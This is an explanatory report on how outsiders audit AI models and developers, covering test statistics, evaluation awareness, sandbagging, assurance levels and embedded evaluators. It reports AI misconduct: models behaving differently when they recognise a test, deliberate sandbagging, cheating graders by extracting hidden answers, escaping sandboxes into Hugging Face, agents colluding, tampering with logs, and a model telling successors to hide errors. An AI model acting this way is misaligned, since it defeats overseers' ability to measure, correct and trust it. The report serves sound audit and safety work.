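The bound also covers only the conditions the auditor tested. If the auditor wrote in English and the hospital's staff write in Polish, or if the hospital later connects the assistant to its patient records, 3,000 tests without a failure don't bound the failure rate under the new conditions. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real users. The test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most of those users were not attackers, though, so the comparison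 can't show whether the tests resemble real attacks.

### Finding a failure and finding none

An outsider with ordinary access can refute the claim "our model never gives this information" with one reproducible failure, but no number of clean tests can prove it. One failure would not refute the hospital's 99% claim, which allows for some failures. The auditor must also check that the failure is real. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), automated graders flagged some models for sabotage, but every flagged case that human reviewers examined was a false alarm.

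Passing a set of tests without a failure is stronger evidence of safety when the failure rate in question is higher. Kaur compares a model that fails at some rate with one that fails half as often. Suppose the hospital thinks it is equally likely to have either model, and the auditor runs 520 tests without a failure. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the probability that the hospital has the worse model falls from 50% to 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%, while one failure in the 520 tests would raise it from 50% to 61%.

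Using better testers can teach an outsider more than running extra tests. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a team of experts finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and wrongly condemns 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. A fixed list of requests would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of requests and acceptable ones on 0.05%. But if the experts also condemned 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would lower the probability only to 40%.

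An auditor can estimate the 90% figure by testing a model already known to be unsafe. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but rarely publish how often their tests catch them. Without that figure, the hospital cannot tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test is weak.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model responds to the auditor's requests as it would to anyone else's. That assumption is doubtful if the model can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness.

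*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use; 413 were from tests and 333 from real use. Each model was asked using up to five questions, chosen to best bring out its ability. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, and are valid only if the models answer honestly. They don't show how often a model thinks about tests unprompted.

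An auditor could search transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but would miss many cases in which a model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. All six distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones internally, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts gave no sign of it. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

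A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports on an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, varied the apparent identity of the person asking but kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the person appeared to be an AI company employee. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do.

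Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments, including a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. In that study, Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed reasoning about being tested in a model's chain of thought, which changed how often the model took covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests by altering its internal calculations. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios.

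Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to the written reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognising a test and acting differently, though it studied the change in behaviour closely in just one model. The effect probably varies by model and task, so an auditor can't assume that a new model lacks it.

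A good test result is harder to interpret when the model may suspect it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked four models to act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. They acknowledge that a model might commit sabotage only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

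The simulation was realistic enough that, on ordinary coding tasks, no model could tell it from real use more than 62% of the time. But the sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real work did. Better simulation may not fix this, because few real users put a model in such scenarios.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people during a cyber test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of some of their results because it recognised their simulations too often. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than its predecessors, but they think this may be partly because it suspected it was being tested. A model may also behave worse when it thinks nothing real is at stake. Mythos 5's reasoning had wrongly described the people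 it targeted as simulated. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation.

Suppose the assistant never fails when it recognises a test but fails on 2% of the dangerous requests it believes are real. The hospital's 99% claim is then false. If the assistant recognises nine test requests in ten, an auditor who sends 3,000 will see about six failures instead of sixty. Using the standard calculation, the auditor would put the failure rate below 0.4% and accept the false claim. Sending more requests would make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure.

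At least one outside evaluator, according to Heidari and colleagues, declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether the model reliably pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model so often said that it was being tested. A less drastic option, recommended by Li and colleagues, is for evaluators to publish a measure of test recognition beside every safety result.

### Models that underperform on purpose

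A developer may claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen. The model could make this claim look true by deliberately doing badly on tests of that ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether experts could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. One team prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave the other three harmless habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could question the models, read transcripts and examine their internal calculations, but could not train them. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

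The investigators then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing. But training was the most useful method. Training on a single correct worked example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

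The first team deliberately made the experiment hard by training its models to deceive, so it resembles the case of a dishonest developer more than that of a model that learns to sandbag by accident. With only one team of investigators and one base model, it also can't show how often detection would fail in general. The comparison of methods is more informative. Questioning the models and reading their answers failed against sandbaggers that imitated a weaker model, while the most effective method required permission to train the models. An auditor who finds that a model can't do something dangerous should therefore state whether anyone tried training it to do better.

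### When the result depends on the scoring rule

Even when a model performs as well as it can, evaluators have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) published three very different estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

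GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when METR evaluated it. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up, and the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
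| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded from OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. An evaluator who checked only whether the final answers passed would have counted cheating as success and reported a much higher figure.

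The hospital's test could have the same problem. Suppose the assistant answers 10 of 2,000 dangerous requests outright, and declines another 40 but still gives some useful detail. The failure rate is 0.5% if those 40 count as refusals, which makes the developer's claim true, but 2.5% if they don't, which makes it false. The contract therefore needs to specify whether such partial answers count as refusals.

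### The case for access beyond black-box testing

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument for giving auditors more than black-box access, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside evaluators of leading proprietary models were publicly known to have only black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues objected that a model can receive so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. They also argued that testers can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

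An auditor with white-box access can retrain the model and can also calculate which changes to a request make a harmful answer more likely, which is faster than finding them by trial and error. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the training data, source code, documentation and internal test results, because these could show where to look for problems.

Later evidence supports much of this argument. In the sandbagging experiment, training revealed abilities that questioning did not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then made it behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal calculations, which an outsider who can only send messages cannot do.

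But the same sandbagging experiment shows that white-box access may not be enough. The internal detectors correctly indicated one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the harmless models' odd habits, and the investigators found the results hard to trust. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought and still could not produce a firm estimate. It also warned that it might worry more if future models misbehave less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which pre-release testing does not normally provide.

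Developers resist such access partly because they fear the theft of weights and design details. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it also claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

One proposed compromise lets auditors run any analysis they like on the model, over a restricted online connection or in a secure room, but prevents them from copying its weights. The developer might still control the computers, so the auditor would also have to make sure the developer hadn't substituted a different model.

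## What does a full audit examine, and how much confidence can it give?

An auditor who only tests the assistant, even in a secure room, cannot tell whether the developer reported all its own results or whether anyone inside the company doubted them. To find out, the auditor needs internal records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues concluded that nobody was auditing AI developers this thoroughly at the end of 2025. They proposed a procedure that borrows from financial auditing and other industries, and outside reviewers have carried out parts of it.

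### From the claim to the report

An audit starts with a contract that sets its scope, and with criteria for how much evidence is enough. In the hospital's case, the auditor would choose the test requests and set the pass mark before seeing any results, so that nobody could change them later to support the 99% figure. Brundage and colleagues note that there are no generally accepted, detailed criteria for advanced AI, so auditors have to draw on regulations, technical standards, industry practice and the company's own promises. They also must be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

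METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a broader claim, Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen. For each main claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed.

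Next, the auditor gets access to what it needs to test the claim. For the hospital's claim, that would include the live model, a version with its filters switched off, the test logs and the people who ran the tests. The developer must promise not to look at the auditor's questions or train on them. If it withholds something without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

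METR received Anthropic's unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team and samples of test data. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example, that nobody had trained the model to hide relevant abilities. The answers were company attestations, so METR asked Anthropic to let employees read them, which gave staff a chance to notice anything false.

The auditor then repeats some of the developer's tests. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says assessors usually pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repeating a test can expose coding mistakes, biased scoring or a result that changes with slight rewording of a prompt. But assessors need a nearly identical version of the model and exact records of the original procedure, which are often hard to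 get. They must also check whether the test measured the right thing, because an auditor could perfectly reproduce a score on a pathogen quiz that measured only general knowledge of microbiology.

Interviews help show whether employees follow the written policies. METR wanted to question Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, so it could compare their answers with the company's. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR completed only one interview before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements or stand to gain from a release.

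Decision records, such as release checklists and meeting minutes, show who approved a model and what they knew at the time. If the hospital's developer says that a safety team reviewed the results before release, an auditor can help test that claim by checking whether the approval is dated before or after the release.

Before the auditor finishes, the company can correct factual errors in the draft. The auditor should record the company's objections so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. Sometimes the company also has to correct its own claims. For example, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that is punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible,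 and revised its report. METR had uncovered what looks like an honest error, but it depended on Anthropic to investigate and admit the error. METR also had no way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power went into training newer models.

The final report should state its scope, including the model version and safeguards it covers, as well as anything the auditor could not examine, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommended changes. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. METR published its review about ten weeks after starting it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but thought the company was too confident that it would notice if the model had harmful goals, since the model might act on them without writing them down.

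### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels. A level describes how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, so an audit at a high level could still conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. The table gives the group's January 2026 estimates of each level's readiness. The estimates for AAL-2 and above assumed that somebody would invest in the necessary methods.

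| Level | Duration and readiness | What auditors see and do | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; possible already | Query several versions with filters on and off; read the chain of thought and log-probabilities; review selected documents; interview key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
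| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; early to mid-2026 | Get grey-box access; rerun a sample of internal tests; read decision records; interview staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps early 2027 | Get white-box access to all models; examine any decision; monitor systems and computing use continuously | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
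| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps late 2027 | Send in several independent teams; make unannounced inspections; use tamper-evident logs; test hardware samples | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Auditors at the lower levels can find errors but are unlikely to detect deception. Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 records of the assistant's answers, and its staff mistakenly marked 50 dangerous answers as refusals. An auditor who checks 60 records at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. But if the developer deletes those 50 records before the auditor arrives, the auditor will find no mistakes even after checking all 950 that remain. To catch the deletion, the auditor needs evidence that the records are complete, such as a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

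At AAL-1, auditors take most company statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that their sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they have to trust their monitoring systems and at least one honest, competent auditor. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for cases where the parties would exploit any chance to cheat, such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

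They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

Companies would also have to tell readers which level an audit reached. Financial auditors have long struggled with the "expectations gap", in which the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. A hospital that sees only the word "audited" could likewise assume that an AI audit promises more than it does.

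### What the hospital would learn

In an AAL-1 audit of the 99% claim, the auditor would spend a few weeks sending private test requests to the model, with its filters on and off. The auditor would also read an overview of the safeguards and talk to a few key employees. If all went well, the auditor could report that its tests gave no sign of a failure rate above 1%. The hospital would have a result from someone other than the seller, but it would still have to take the developer's word that its doctors use the tested version.

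An AAL-2 audit would take months. The auditor would rerun some of the developer's tests, check who approved the release, and compare statistical patterns in the audited model's answers with those of the deployed model. These checks could expose selective reporting or model substitution. The auditor would also use some access to the model's internal workings to look for sandbagging. But the audit might never examine this hospital's installation, where someone could have switched off a filter, so the hospital would still need to check its own settings.

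A hospital that pays $100,000 a year for an assistant would not commission a $1 million audit by itself. If 200 hospitals relied on the same audit and split its cost equally, each would pay $5,000.

### Why one safe model does not make a safe company

An auditor can assess a model correctly but still misjudge the company by treating one part as if it represented the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

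The simplest kind is portfolio blindness, where an auditor examines only the best-known model and may miss the most dangerous one. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, copies customised for particular clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audited model can also become riskier without retraining if the developer loosens a filter, connects a new tool or sends some requests to a different model. After this configuration drift, the audit no longer describes the system in use.

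Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. The hospital's assistant might refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen, yet answer ten harmless-looking questions in separate conversations, and those answers together could explain how. The last kind of error, boundary mismatch, arises when a company protects its public service well but its research computers badly. A thief who copied the model's weights from those computers could run it without the filters the auditor had tested.

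An audit that covers only public products can miss risks from models a developer uses internally. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environments and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, with reduced safeguards.

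For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Greenblatt's summary (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheating. They also tried to tamper with logs, whereas auditors usually worry that the company will falsify its records.

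The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But OpenAI defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July. Finding the causes would take far more than six days of access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also considers narrower investigations useful because they can establish basic facts sooner.

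Outsiders can also examine internal models before something goes wrong. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. The assessment covered more of each company's activity than a test of one product would, but it looked at only one type of risk over a single month.

### When the conclusion is right but the evidence is weak

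METR also reviewed two of Anthropic's later risk reports. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several supporting claims were weak. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had made those tests less sensitive.

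In May, METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR gives details in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a version that anticipates Anthropic's corrections. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be very informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modestly improved tools.

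The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a probability below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the probability was 40% would all have given that answer. Five employees initially answered differently. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Because Anthropic selected people whose answers implied more risk, the follow-up could make the result look safer but could hardly make it look worse. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that as a no.

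METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it. Humans might still choose the direction while AI systems did the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

Even so, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own test results and the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. In March, too, it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who must report before a model's release has no public record to draw on, and neither does one auditing a model that a company uses only internally.

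These reviews also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May review, but let METR publish it without redactions. According to the commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, could have requested an outside review for the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

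Brundage and colleagues mention another early example, an outside review of the safety work OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, but do not assign the review an assurance level. OpenAI published the model's weights, so anyone can test gpt-oss without permission, but outsiders still need OpenAI's help to learn how it tested the model before release. The timing of such a review matters more than usual because OpenAI cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

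### Checking a company against its own rules

Many developers have published safety frameworks, policies describing which dangerous abilities they will look for and what they will do if they find them. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with one in May 2025. They distinguish a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and how the company applies it are good enough. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission compliance reviews.

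Such a review can be very shallow. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts. The company announces only that a review took place, and it doesn't delay any release to wait for the result. In the most comprehensive version, accountants and AI specialists review the company every year, inspecting its technical systems and checking it against a detailed list of controls. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

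The Frontier Model Forum describes a more limited role for outsiders, and its report doesn't cover broader auditing or checks on legal compliance. It says outsiders may confirm a developer's work, test a model with their own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. Confirmation can include tracing the reasoning from test results to a safety conclusion, much as METR did. The main difference is that the Forum expects developers to choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their methods and follow problems across the company.

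A company can always pass a compliance review if it writes easy rules for itself. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's framework, which said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic would have complied whether or not it sought that input. A company that expects a strict review also has a reason to make its next framework vaguer. Frameworks have gaps as well. Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of leading developers and found that they fully covered information security but only partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence.

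The objection is right about safety, but compliance reviews can still show whether a company tells the truth. Suppose the hospital's developer promised to retest the assistant after every update but retested it after only three of five updates. The hospital would have good reason to doubt the developer's other promises, even if the retests did little to make the assistant safer. Reviewers can also list the promises that are too vague to check, which would put some pressure on the company to rewrite them.

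The hospital learns much less from a pass. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic surveyed its employees and recorded the result might have found no problem except the missing answer. METR checked whether the survey showed that the risk was very low, and found that it did not. To answer such questions consistently, auditors need standards that the company did not write. Brundage and colleagues found few in existing regulations, which generally require developers to have a safety policy but often set few requirements for what it must achieve.

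## What access do evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have?

METR's reviews of an Anthropic risk report earlier in 2026 relied on material that Anthropic supplied: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator in that position learns only what it thinks to ask about and what the company agrees to send. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. The agreements they signed were quite different, although the two companies had made nearly the same promise.

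### From pledge to contract

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give evaluators similar access, which he called "employee-like". CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reports that Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and to find its blind spots.

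Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, which contains a looser promise. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes it as a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which a company could do without having any evaluator work inside the company.

The evaluator Apollo Research argued for more access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the copy saved at the end of training, shortly before release. They could not see how the company used its models internally or whether its monitoring covered every use. In an assessment dated 9 July 2026, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals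 that the developers did not intend. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI blamed mainly on an internal model, happened the same week. Apollo had an interest in arguing for embedded evaluators because it wanted to become one, but the break-in supports its argument.

Negotiations over the details were difficult. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But judging a model's risks may require information that a company considers valuable intellectual property. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

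### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far.

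Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material, or the models' architecture (their internal design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of architectural details because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after an internal review, when the stakes are high enough. Withholding them could matter because a model's design partly determines how much of its reasoning appears as readable text. Anthropic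 also requires the embedded team to keep its work secret from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR can tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself.

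This right helps readers interpret a redacted report. METR could write that Anthropic removed a figure for computing power and that the report's conclusion doesn't depend on it, or that Anthropic removed the main evidence for the conclusion and that METR disagreed with the removal. A sensible reader would trust the conclusion much less in the second case, but couldn't tell the two cases apart without METR's comment.

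Evaluators in the lowest tier have less protection because they need Anthropic's permission to publish. In a hypothetical example, if they finished six favourable reviews and four critical ones, and Anthropic approved all the favourable ones but only half of the critical ones, 75% of the published reviews would be favourable, compared with 60% of all the reviews. Anthropic did allow SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, to publish a pilot review of an earlier risk report. SecureBio is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 report. This review is more relevant than METR's work to the hospital's concern about pathogens, but SecureBio needs permission to publish it.

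Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some details would help malicious actors and others are commercially sensitive. Newer partners start with less access while they show that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work. The concern about secrecy is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

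Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most obvious difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks don't choose their examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI promised them "deep access" to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor receives the access OpenAI considers necessary for the task. This can include checkpoints from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

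Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps and possible improvements in OpenAI's alignment tests for post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour.

METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misaligned behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. METR can query checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts at tasks and see what the monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within the run. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would test the monitors.

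Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He has a point, because although Goodfire may well make the models safer, a buyer who wants to check one of OpenAI's claims will get more from an assessor whose main job is to report to the public.

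METR now works with both companies. At Anthropic, its team can look across the company's systems much as an internal risk team would. At OpenAI, it can choose what to look for, but only within one training run, so its alignment assessment would miss the worst problem if that problem arose in a different run.

### What would refute Apollo's four claims?

Apollo's pilot is the clearest example of an embedded evaluation built around specific claims. Six Apollo staff members will work inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months if they work full time. By comparison, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent a total of six days on site.

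Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. In OpenAI's version, Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training gave models no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), do not bring out subversion.
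3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo had proposed stronger wording six weeks earlier, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). It wanted developers to be able to say that strong tests suggest a model has no propensity for subversion, and that subversive reasoning "would be detected". OpenAI's versions are easier to satisfy, because a test can miss a tendency the model has, and a monitor can overlook reasoning that a careful human reader would have found. Apollo's announcement of the pilot also uses "detectable", so readers of its reports should check which version it has confirmed.

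**Training incentives.** Apollo will see code, datasets and records of reinforcement learning, including rewards and any available reasoning. Higher rewards for a model when it deceived its overseers would count against the claim. Apollo can also compare checkpoints. If later ones are more inclined to subversion than earlier ones, training probably contributed.

OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions. These findings give some reason for concern and show the kind of evidence Apollo might find, though they don't prove that training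 rewarded subversion.

One reproducible case of subversion in a strong test would refute the second claim. If Apollo finds none, readers need to know how often the same tests catch models already known to be subversive, and whether the models recognised that they were being tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that testing several interacting agents introduces many more sources of variation than testing a single model.

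**Internal use.** A single recorded attempt would refute the third claim. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs in July are obvious candidates, but Apollo can examine only the models and periods specified in its agreement. The claim could therefore be true of everything Apollo examines and still be false of OpenAI as a whole.

If Apollo finds no attempts, the value of that result depends on how reliably OpenAI's monitors detect them. Suppose the monitors detect each attempt with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that they miss all k attempts is (1 − d)ᵏ, and in that case the records would show no attempts. If models made three attempts, monitors that detect 90% of attempts would miss all three 0.1% of the time, while monitors that detect 30% would miss all three 34% of the time.

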